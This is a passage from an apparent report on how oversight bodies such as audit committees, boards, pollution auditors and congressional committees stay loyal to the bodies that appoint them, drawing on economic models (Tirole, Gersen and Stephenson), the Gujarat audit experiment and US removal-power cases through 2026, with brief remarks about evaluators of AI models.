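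Better audits can reduce the two committees' joint gain. Suppose the facts are worth 10 to each committee, an audit costs 2.2, and two audits succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that one audit succeeds | What a second audit is worth to the committee buying it | Audits bought | Chance of learning the facts | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2 | 84% | 12.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1 | 70% | 11.8 |

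When an audit has a 60% chance of working, each committee finds it worth paying for a second one in case the first fails. If a better method raises that chance to 70%, the first audit is reliable enough that neither committee will pay for another, so they end up knowing less than before. A second audit would still raise their joint gain to 13.8.

Gailmard also finds that giving the committees a stronger interest in oversight makes them more likely to audit too little, because each committee then benefits more from the other's audits. Private rewards, such as publicity for exposing waste, make a committee more willing to pay for an audit itself. This is an argument for making one parent responsible for checking a shared overseer and splitting the cost among all the parents. Otherwise, if a group of states gives every member the right to inspect their common agency, none of them may do it.

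### Parents who do not pay attention

In the models so far, the parent uses whatever information it gets. Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc challenged this assumption in 2015. They reviewed research on public agencies and found that the bodies supposed to hold agencies to account often showed little interest in the information they received, which they called "forum drift" by analogy with the more familiar worry that an agent will drift from its principal.

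Other evidence is more encouraging, at least for the US Congress. Selin's exploratory analysis suggests that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for the job. But Congress has large staffs and press coverage of its hearings, so a part-time board without them may well pay less attention.

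A parent's inattention is also hard to measure. If a board never questions its committee, the board may be neglecting it, or the committee may be behaving well because it expects questions. A parent's response to a bad report is therefore better evidence of its attention than the number of meetings it holds.

Several earlier results change if the parent is inattentive. In the planted-fault example, if the board checks the inspector's reports against its list only half the time and pays him nothing otherwise, the minimum reward for finding a planted fault doubles from 20 to 40. If the committee knows that nobody will enforce the ceiling on its discretion, it will ignore the ceiling, and with a bias of 0.3 the board then does worse than if it had guessed for itself.

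A limit can hold even when the board is not paying attention, if somebody else has a reason to enforce it. If the resolution allows the committee to require at most twelve weeks of testing and it orders thirteen, management will object, because it wants to start selling. But if the resolution sets a minimum of six weeks and the committee orders four, management has no reason to complain. An inattentive board can therefore restrain an overcautious committee more easily than it can restrain a lax committee. The board should have somebody other than the company check that the committee respects any minimum.

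### What the overseer should have to report

A parent with little time needs reports that are hard to suppress and easy to act on. One way is to let any member of the overseer send the parent a minority report, which the chair may not edit or delay. A dissenting member has read the secret files, so he can report problems that no outsider could. Suppose a committee of four has hidden a problem, and each member independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 59%, compared with 20% if only the chair may write to the parent. The advantage shrinks if one party leader chose all four, since they may all have the same reason to keep quiet. A dissenter may also be serving a faction, so his report should cite documents that the parent can check.

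Speaking directly with the overseer's staff helps when all the overseer's members agree to hide something. Each quarter, directors might interview three of the committee's analysts, chosen by lot, without the chair present. Because the interviews happen whether or not anyone has complained, an analyst who reports a problem is harder to identify.

If the committee reports only when it has something to say, the board can't tell a quiet quarter from a hidden problem. Requiring a report on the first day of every quarter, even when there is nothing to report, solves this because the board will notice if one doesn't arrive. A report on an irreversible decision should reach the board before the decision takes effect.

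The overseer should also have to list everything it asked for and did not get, including documents, tests and interviews. A director who cannot follow a technical report can still see that management withheld three of the 40 documents the committee requested. The list can usually leave out secret contents, so members of the parent who aren't allowed to read the file can still see the list. Outside evaluators of AI models, who depend on developers for access, could keep the same kind of list. In case the board is inattentive, its resolution can require a release to wait until the missing documents arrive or the board votes to go ahead without them.

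## How overseers come to serve those they oversee

Reporting duties help only if the overseer writes down what it finds, and the overseen party may be willing to reward it for staying silent. Economists call such a bargain collusion, whether it is explicit or unspoken. An overseer's loyalty therefore depends largely on what the overseen party can offer and what the parent does to compete.

### The price of an honest report

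The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper revised and published in 1986. A principal (the parent) hires a supervisor (the overseer) to watch an agent (the overseen party). In the 1986 version, as Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) explains, the agent knows how productive his work can be, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this productivity, which he can hide but not forge.

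Suppose half of a company's products cost 20 to test properly and half cost 30. The engineers know which are which, but the board doesn't, so it grants 30 every time to make sure the expensive ones get tested, and the engineers keep 10 on each cheap one. The board then hires an inspector, who finds proof of the true cost in 60% of cases. If he proves that a product is cheap to test, the board grants only 20. This happens with 30% of products, so an honest inspector saves the board 3 per product on average.

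The engineers lose 10 each time he reports such proof, so they would give up to 10 to have it hidden. An inspector on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. But the two sides have to disguise the favour, which usually reduces its value. If 40% is lost, the inspector receives at most 6, so the board can secure an honest report by paying him at least 6 for it. In general, if the overseen party would lose *S* from a report and a fraction *k* of the favour's value is lost in passing it, honest reporting requires a reward of at least (1 − *k*)*S*. In Tirole's model nothing is lost, so the reward would have to match the full 10.

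Paying 6 for 30% of products costs the board an average of 1.8 per product, which leaves it 1.2 of the 3 it saves. It can keep more if the inspector accepts a lower salary in return for the chance of rewards. An inspector who doesn't mind risk would accept a salary 1.8 lower, and collusion would then cost the board nothing, as Mookherjee explains for the full model. Most people dislike an income that depends on what they happen to find, and would want extra pay for the risk.

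The board can also reduce the stake, for example by granting 25 for every product and accepting less thorough testing of the expensive ones. The engineers would then have only 5 to hide, and a reward of 3 would keep the inspector honest. The best contract in Tirole's model combines a reward for the supervisor with weaker incentives for the agent. Even a parent that prevents every corrupt bargain is therefore worse off than it would be if such bargains were impossible.

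An inspector who costs little may be worth hiring just for proof that a product is expensive to test, even if he is too afraid of risk to work for rewards. Such proof helps the engineers, so nobody pays him to hide it, and the board can believe him when he brings it.

These results hold only if the inspector cannot invent evidence. If he could, the reward would encourage false reports, as in Rahman's restaurant, and he could also extort money from the engineers by threatening to file one. In Kessler's model (*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, 2000), a supervisor monitors an agent's effort, and the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that he cannot fabricate. A board should therefore pay an inspector for the documents or samples he produces, not for his opinion.

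The engineers may also pay the inspector before he finds anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring. In the example, suppose the inspector would give up 0.5 to avoid the effort of looking for proof, and the engineers know the product is cheap. If he looks, they lose 10 with a probability of 60%, so they would pay up to 6 to stop him, of which he would receive 3.6. Looking would also earn him an expected reward of 3.6, but it would take effort, so the board must raise the reward from 6 to about 6.8. The paper finds that the principal can ignore this kind of bargain when monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort.

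Outside checks reduce both the bribe and the reward needed to keep the inspector honest. Mookherjee describes a 1993 extension by Kofman and Lawarrée, in which an external auditor cross-checks an internal one who may be colluding with the workers. Suppose an outside auditor re-examines 20% of the inspector's files and always finds any proof he has hidden, and the inspector faces a penalty of 15 if caught. The proof then stays hidden only 80% of the time, so the engineers will pay at most 8 to hide it, of which 4.8 reaches the inspector. Subtracting his expected penalty of 3 leaves 1.8, so a reward of 1.8 is enough to keep him honest, compared with 6 before.

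### Favours other than money

Tirole expected most hidden favours to take forms other than cash, because the principal might discover a payment and use it as evidence. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always claim to have hired them for their talent. Contractors may also take the blame for an official's mistakes or keep quiet about decisions they think are wrong. Workers can make a foreman's life easier by not complaining about him to his superiors. Tirole also counts affection and respect among these favours.

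A favour of this kind may be worth at least as much to the overseer as the overseen party gives up to provide it. Suppose hiring a former inspector costs a company only 2 more than hiring somebody else, because he is a useful employee, and the job is worth 8 to him. If the company had 10 at stake, it would gladly offer him the job, and the board's reward of 6 would no longer be enough. The reward has to match the value to the overseer of the best favour the overseen party would be willing to give. Friendship takes almost nothing from the giver and can be worth a good deal to someone who spends most of his working week among the people he inspects.

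Access can be a favour too, because an overseer who depends on the company for documents and interviews may soften a report to keep them coming. Owning shares can sway an overseer without any offer from the company. If a committee member owns $500,000 of the company's shares and an adverse finding would lower their price by 4%, reporting it would cost him $20,000.

Nobody can enforce such a bargain in court, so it usually depends on the two sides continuing to deal with each other. Tirole concluded that long relationships make collusion easier. He thought this helped to explain why organisations move supervisors between posts, why France has corps of mobile civil servants with secure jobs, and why firms pay for outside consultants who know less about them than their own managers do. A parent that rotates its overseers loses experience, as the Senate did when it limited service on its intelligence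 committee to eight years. Rotation also does little to prevent collusion when the overseer's reward is a job that begins after they leave.

The parent is at a disadvantage if it tries to build its own long relationship with the overseer. The engineers know what they did, so they can tell whether the inspector kept his side of the bargain. The board can learn whether he is loyal only by comparing many reports with what was later discovered. People at the top of an organisation also tend to leave their posts sooner than those further down.

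A parent that fears collusion may take away the overseer's discretion. Tirole gives the example of a foreman who knows whether a worker has a good reason to be absent but has no power to excuse him. Fixed rules leave the foreman with no favors to sell, but they also ignore what he knows. In the model of the ceiling, a board limited its committee because the two wanted different things. Here the board might limit even a committee that shares its aims exactly, because somebody else can pay the committee to depart from them.

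So having few scandals is also poor evidence that collusion doesn't matter, since the organisation may have stopped asking its supervisors for anything worth hiding. Tirole's evidence was mostly casual. He relied in part on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found in the 1960s that foremen in a French accounting office and in the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

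In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how often overseers hide what they know and how much this changes under better incentives. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The regulator is the parent, the auditors are its overseers, and the factories are the parties they oversee.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

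The safeguards already in the rules did little good. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants in the experiment's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave most of them only a formal review.

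The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random (233 plants) for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
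- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the comparison group, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with measurements the colleges took at the same plants soon afterwards.

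| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks that found them in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of compliant readings in audits minus share in repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. At plants that hired their own auditor, only 7% of audits reported particle levels above the limit, while 59% of repeat checks found them above it. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

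The last row gives the main result. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as complying with the law. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

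The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

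The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the parent was likely to act on them.

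Each part of the new system corresponds to something in Tirole's model. Random assignment and central payment removed the most valuable favour a plant could offer, the next contract. Repeat checks made hidden pollution more likely to be found, and the bonus rewarded accuracy directly. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and there were too few plants to test each one separately.

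Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the auditors' bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

The parts may also work only together. If auditors were paid a higher fee without repeat checks, they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If the plant still chose its auditor, the auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, which could offset the effect of repeat checks. A parent that adopted only the cheapest part could easily get no benefit.

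The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, under either system. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

The regulator adopted much of the system. Its leaders approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks in 2012 and put the changes into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also reports that the new guidelines require random assignment and double-checking.

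Pollution is easier to check than many things an overseer looks at, because a second person can repeat the reading a few days later. Duflo and colleagues suggest that such checks can replace the planted faults in Rahman's contract, since pollution varies on its own and the auditor cannot know the right answer without measuring. Judgements about a new technology may be much harder to repeat. But the conflict of interest is common. In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and AI developers often choose and pay the outside evaluators who test their models.

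### Boards that the chief executive helped to fill

An overseen party that can influence who is appointed to oversee it has less need to offer favours afterwards. In a large company, the shareholders are the parent, the board oversees management on their behalf, and the chief executive is the overseen party. Shareholders elect the directors, but usually from a list that the board prepares, often after hearing from the chief executive.

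The obvious remedy, filling the board with directors who owe the chief executive nothing, has a drawback that Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira identified in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it needs information from him for both. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to interfere. An independent board monitors him more strictly, so he may tell it less.

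Suppose a chief executive can tell the board facts about a project he likes. The board's advice would then be worth 4 to him, but he would lose 10 if the informed board overruled him. An independent board would overrule him half the time, so he would lose 1 on average by speaking (4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1), and he keeps quiet. A friendly board would overrule him a fifth of the time, so he would gain 2 on average (4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2), and he tells it the facts. If the shareholders value the advice at 6 and each justified overruling at 10, the friendly board is worth 8 to them (6 + 0.2 × 10). The independent board is worth nothing to them, assuming it can do nothing useful without the facts.

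When a board depends on the chief executive for information, shareholders do best if it still overrules him sometimes. The chief executive in the example will share what he knows with any board that would overrule him less than 40% of the time. A board just below that point is worth almost 10 to the shareholders, compared with 6 for one that never overrules him. An independent board that could get the facts without his help would be worth 11. The case for friendly directors therefore depends on his power to withhold information, and it weakens if the board has its own staff or a right to see the files.

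In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They called this share "co-option", on the theory that such directors feel some loyalty to the chief executive. In large American companies, chief executives with more co-opted boards were paid more and were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. Their companies also invested more.

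A director can be formally independent and still be co-opted. Suppose eight of a board's ten directors have no business or family ties to the company, but five of those eight joined under the current chief executive. The usual measure of independence is 80%, but only 30% of the board is both independent and appointed before the chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that the second figure was a better predictor of how closely a board monitored management.

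Their evidence is weaker than Gujarat's in one respect, because nobody assigned directors to companies at random. Co-option rises almost automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and those who stay for many years may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Some directors who join after a chief executive takes office may also have been appointed against his wishes.

Adams and Ferreira also expect a friendly board to monitor more gently, so the findings do not refute them. Data on pay and dismissals cannot show whether shareholders lose overall, because that also depends on what the chief executive told each board and what the board's advice was worth. A parent choosing an overseer can still use both results. It should record who proposed each member and when, and give the overseer a way to get information that does not depend on the overseen party's goodwill.

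### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The United States Congress gave one committee an unusually strong right to information, but critics still accused the committee of serving the industry it oversaw. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the country's nuclear programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party.

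Unlike most joint committees of Congress, which can only study a subject, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and it had sole jurisdiction over almost all nuclear legislation. The 1946 act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the commission had to report what it was doing without being asked. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required other agencies to provide nuclear information on request. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged the committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

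The committee used much of this power to demand more nuclear technology. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 leading Democrats on the committee tried to make the government build large power reactors itself, because they thought the commission was moving too slowly. A year later, two members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, sponsored a law that limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

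By the early 1970s, opponents of nuclear power were accusing the committee of promoting the industry whose safety it should have been checking. Its members had reasons to favour the industry even without bribes. Several came from states with large nuclear sites, such as Anderson's New Mexico, which had the Los Alamos laboratory, and the committee became more important as the nuclear programme grew. Because so much of the work was secret, few other members of Congress knew enough to contradict the committee.

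The committee's defenders can point to times when it checked the people it oversaw. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its safety advisers, whose report it did not publish. Anderson objected, and the 1957 law on accident payments also gave the advisers permanent legal status and required publication of their reports on reactor licences. The committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout that year. In 1960 some of its members toured bases in Europe, found American nuclear weapons poorly guarded, and urged the government to protect them better. President Kennedy later ordered electronic locks for such weapons. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission named the committee as one possible model for overseeing intelligence.

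The record only partly fits capture. A captured committee would have followed the commission's wishes, but this one often pushed the commission to go faster than it wanted. Most of Congress in the 1950s also supported nuclear power and a larger arsenal, so the committee may have been doing what Congress wanted when it promoted both. It is less clear whether Congress would have wanted the same if it had known what the committee knew about the risks. Congress had little chance to learn about those risks, because the committee was its main source on the subject.

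Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving the licensing of reactors to one new agency and most of the remaining work to another. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over legislation. Congress abolished the committee later that year and divided its work among several others. Distrust of the committee's closeness to the industry contributed to this decision, as did the retirement of senior members and other committees' wish to share in energy policy. The abolition therefore does not prove that the committee had been disloyal.

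## Terms of office, removal and changes in the parent

A parent that doubts its overseer can dismiss members, refuse to reappoint them, or cut their budget. These options are usually quicker than abolishing the body, which took Congress thirty-one years in the case of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes two ways such powers help. The parent can replace bad overseers with better ones, and overseers who want to keep their posts have a reason to behave well.

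The threat of dismissal weakens as a committee member's term runs out, unless he hopes for reappointment. Suppose a company offers him a favour worth 4 to him if he keeps quiet about a failed test, and there is a one in five chance that the board will find out and dismiss him. If he values the rest of his term at 30, he expects to lose 6 by keeping quiet, so he refuses. In his last year, when he values the rest of his term at only 10, he expects to lose 2, so he accepts.

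A budget cut is a cruder penalty because it also hurts the parent. If ten analysts each read five files a year and the board stops paying three of them, fifteen fewer files get read each year.

### When fear of removal makes an overseer worse

Gersen and Stephenson show that a board can respond sensibly to everything it sees and still push its committee into wrong decisions. They call this over-accountability. It arises because the board cannot read the evidence, so the decision that serves the board best may not be the one that makes the committee look good.

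Suppose the directors believe a product is 70% likely to be safe. The committee's tests give the right answer 90% of the time, and the product fails them. Out of 100 such products, 27 of the 30 unsafe ones and 7 of the 70 safe ones would fail. A product that fails is therefore 79% likely to be unsafe (27 out of 34), and a loyal committee stops it. The directors cannot follow the test report, so they see only that the committee has stopped a product they thought was probably safe.

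Suppose the directors also suspect that one committee in five is hostile to all releases and would stop every product. A loyal committee stops 34 products in 100 and a hostile one stops all 100, so after a stop the chance that this committee is hostile rises from 20% to 42%. A new committee would have only a 20% chance of being hostile, so the directors have good reason to replace this one. If it had cleared the product, they would have known it was not hostile.

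The members can foresee this. Clearing the product instead of stopping it raises their chance of being wrong from 21% to 79%, but they will still clear it if they value keeping their seats more than about 0.6 times as much as getting one decision right. As more loyal committees do this, a stop looks even worse, until only hostile committees stop anything. A loyal committee then clears every product and is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, which is no better than the board could have done with no committee.

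The directors can now recognise a hostile committee the first time it stops a product. Gersen and Stephenson note that this knowledge may justify some bad decisions if it leads to better overseers later. But if hostile committees also clear products to keep their seats, the directors learn nothing.

Doubts about competence can have a similar but weaker effect. Suppose no committee is hostile, but half are experts who always know the truth, while the other half rely on the 90% tests. If they all follow their evidence, the experts clear 70 products in 100 and the others clear 66. A stop therefore lowers the parent's estimate of the chance that a committee is expert from 50% to 47%. An ordinary committee may then try to look expert by clearing a product that failed its test, which Gersen and Stephenson call pandering. In this example, the incentive to pander disappears once ordinary committees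 clear 4 of the 34 products that fail, because they then clear as many as the experts do and a stop no longer suggests that a committee is ordinary.

The pressure can also push committees in the opposite direction. If the ordinary committees had no tests, they should clear every product, since each is 70% likely to be safe. Only an expert would then have grounds to stop one, so an ordinary committee might stop a few to look expert. Gersen and Stephenson call this posturing. They also describe persistence, in which an agent sticks to a failing policy to look expert, since an expert would have been right the first time. A committee that cleared a product in March might refuse to recall it in June for the same reason.

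The evidence for these effects is mostly indirect. Gersen and Stephenson cite studies finding that elected state judges give harsher sentences just before an election than just after one. This fits the theory, but Gersen and Stephenson admit they cannot establish that the pre-election sentences are harsher than voters would want.

### Remedies and their costs

A board can give its committee less to fear from any one decision by granting it longer terms and broader responsibilities, as Gersen and Stephenson suggest. In the example, a loyal committee would stop five products in a row only about once in 220 times, so a board that dismisses a committee only after five straight stops would almost never punish a loyal one. But a hostile committee would block five products before it was dismissed, and it could keep its seats indefinitely by clearing one product in five.

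Members limited to a single term do not need to please the board to be reappointed. But the board then has to replace even good members with people it knows less about.

Another remedy is to hide the committee's individual decisions from the board and show it only their results. Committee members would have no reason to pick the popular option if the board never learned what they picked. But serious accidents are too rare for the board to learn much from them, and it is hard to publish results without revealing the decisions behind them. If only short-term results are visible, the committee also has a reason to favour those over long-term results.

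The board could instead make the tempting option more burdensome. If ignorant committees stop products to look expert, requiring a long written justification for every stop would discourage them more than it would discourage experts, who also want the stop for its own sake. The board has to know which mistake it is correcting, because the same requirement makes matters worse where loyal committees already stop too few products.

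Gersen and Stephenson give most attention to adding another overseer. Suppose an outside reviewer, whom the board cannot dismiss, rereads each file and is right 90% of the time, independently of the committee's tests. If the reviewer supports a stop, the chance that the committee is hostile falls from 42% to 25%. That is close enough to 20% that the board will keep the committee if it finds replacing it troublesome. A loyal committee whose tests show a failure can expect the reviewer's support 74% of the time. Its members would then clear the product only if they cared at least 2.2 times as much about keeping their seats as about getting the decision right, up from 0.6 times without the reviewer.

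A reviewer who cannot lose his post has less reason to work hard, and the board cannot easily remove him if he does the job badly. Giving him a veto would make his work matter more, but it could also make his opinion less informative. Gersen and Stephenson give the example of a court that is right 60% of the time and reviews a president who is right 80% of the time. When the court's own analysis points against the president, there is still a 73% chance that he is right. A sensible court therefore upholds his decision anyway, and the public learns nothing from its approval. A veto can also encourage the original decision-maker to choose something popular but unwise, in the hope that the reviewer will block it.

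If the board can dismiss the reviewer too, he has a reason to agree with the committee. Suppose the reviewer and the committee each have a 70% chance of being expert, and a non-expert is right 60% of the time. Gersen and Stephenson calculate that disagreement lowers the board's estimate of the chance that each is expert to about 40%, while agreement raises it to 78%. The board can reduce this incentive by collecting the reviewer's opinion before he learns what the committee decided.

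### Agents and trustees

These remedies assume that the board wants its committee to decide as the informed board would decide today. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in 2001 that parents also delegate because they distrust their own future decisions. A parent that lacks time or expertise wants an agent, who follows its instructions and changes course when it does, but one that distrusts its future decisions wants a trustee, who must pursue a stated purpose even when the parent would prefer something else. Rogoff's strict central banker is useful for much the same reason. The parent should be able to dismiss an agent easily, but a trustee should be harder to dismiss, because otherwise the parent is not bound to the stated purpose.

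Suppose a board forbids the release of any product with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and expects to want ten exceptions over the next few years. Some will be based on new knowledge, and each of these will leave the company 4 units better off. The others will be prompted by a shortage of money, and each will leave it 3 units worse off. An agent grants all ten exceptions, and a trustee refuses them all.

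| Exceptions the board would regret | Result with an agent | Result with a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | +12 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | −9 | 0 |

With these numbers, the board should choose a trustee if it expects to regret six or more of the ten.

A trustee also needs someone who can hold it to its purpose, such as a court or the people it is supposed to benefit. Otherwise it may use its security to pursue aims of its own. A limit of 1% is fairly easy to enforce. A purpose such as "the public good" is much harder, because a trustee can defend almost any decision as serving it. (Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over some of the company's directors, as a trustee with a broad purpose.)

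### When the parent itself changes

Control of a parent body can pass to people who want something different. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that legislators who create an agency have to worry about both the agency's aims and those of later legislators. Rules that protect the agency from a new majority also make it hard for its creators to correct its errors.

Suppose the present directors want ten weeks of testing and their committee, left alone, would order thirteen. If the board can dismiss the committee, it can hold testing at ten weeks, but new owners could use the same power to cut it to four. If nobody can dismiss the committee, it orders thirteen weeks no matter who controls the board.

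If the present directors protect the committee, they face a certain error of three weeks, and if they don't, they face an error of six weeks if control changes. They should therefore protect it only if they think a change is more likely than not. If the committee wanted only one week too many, they should protect it whenever the chance of a change is above one in six. A parent that expects to lose control therefore has an extra reason to appoint close allies.

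Written limits can reduce both errors. A floor of eight weeks would stop the new owners from going lower, and a ceiling of eleven would stop a protected committee from going higher. Laussel and Long's result about uncertain bias implies that the range should be narrower the less the present board knows about who will later control the decision. The limits work only if the new owners cannot rewrite them.

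The next table compares ways of protecting a committee of five against a new majority on a board of twelve.

| Protection | What the new majority needs to control the committee | When a committee that errs can stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | A simple majority vote | Until the board notices |
| Five-year terms, one ending each year | Two to three years | Until three members' terms end |
| Ten-year terms, one ending every two years | Four to six years | Until three members' terms end |
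| Removal only for cause | Proof of misconduct or neglect | Until terms end, if its mistakes are honest |
| Removal by two-thirds of the board | Eight votes | As long as five directors support it |
| Authority that expires after four years | Refusal to renew it | Until the expiry date |

Long, staggered terms delay a new majority's control of the committee, which is most useful if majorities change often. They fail if the new majority can enlarge the committee, because it can add six seats to a committee of five and take control in a day.

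Allowing removal only for cause protects members who make unpopular decisions, if someone outside the parent judges whether the cause is genuine. But it makes members with bad judgement hard to remove, since a member can be wrong for years without neglecting any duty. Requiring a two-thirds vote for dismissal avoids the need for an outside judge, but the five directors who can block a dismissal may be the ones closest to management.

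An expiry date, by contrast, lets a new majority end the committee's authority by doing nothing. This suits a body whose task may become obsolete. It is dangerous when the overseen party would benefit from having no overseer, since its allies on the board need only delay the renewal vote. A clause that keeps the committee in office until the board votes either way would prevent that.

### Removal power in the United States since 2025

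President Trump's dismissals since January 2025 have tested several of these protections. On 24 January he fired more than a dozen inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste in federal agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Since 2022 the law had required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for such dismissals, but Trump gave neither, Law & Crime reports. Eight of the inspectors sued.

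In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called the breach of the law "obvious", according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, but she did not reinstate the fired inspectors general. She held that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026. A notice rule can at best delay a dismissal, and in this case it did not delay the dismissals.

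The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, checks whether counterterrorism policies respect privacy and civil liberties. Trump removed its three Democratic members in early 2025. Another seat was already vacant, so the board had only one member left, too few to do any significant work. Two of the removed members sued. The statute does not restrict removal, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred a restriction from the board's structure and function. He wrote that dismissal at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The government replied that Congress had written explicit protections for other boards and not for this one, according to WTOP News' *Federal judge blocks Trump's firing of two Democratic members* (2025).

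The case reached a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington in November 2026, along with a dispute over another small board (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent by moving the privacy board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

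Removal power makes an overseer loyal to whoever holds it. If Congress is this board's parent, as Walton's reasoning implies, then the board oversees the executive, and the executive's power to dismiss members makes them loyal to the executive rather than to Congress.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court took a different view of a more powerful body, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress had designed the commission to outlast any one president, with five commissioners from both parties, seven-year terms, and removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, writing only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) recounts. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court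 ruled six to three that the dismissals were lawful and overruled a 1935 precedent.

Chief Justice Roberts treated the commissioners as the president's agents. He wrote that they can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. Justice Sotomayor said in dissent that the decision gave the president a licence to defy the laws he must execute, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

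The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested Congress might never have delegated so much power without the removal protections. The commission's creators gave up some control to make it independent, and a later court removed the independence but left the delegated power in place. Gorsuch expected presidents to veto any attempt to take that power back, so Congress might need enough votes to override them.

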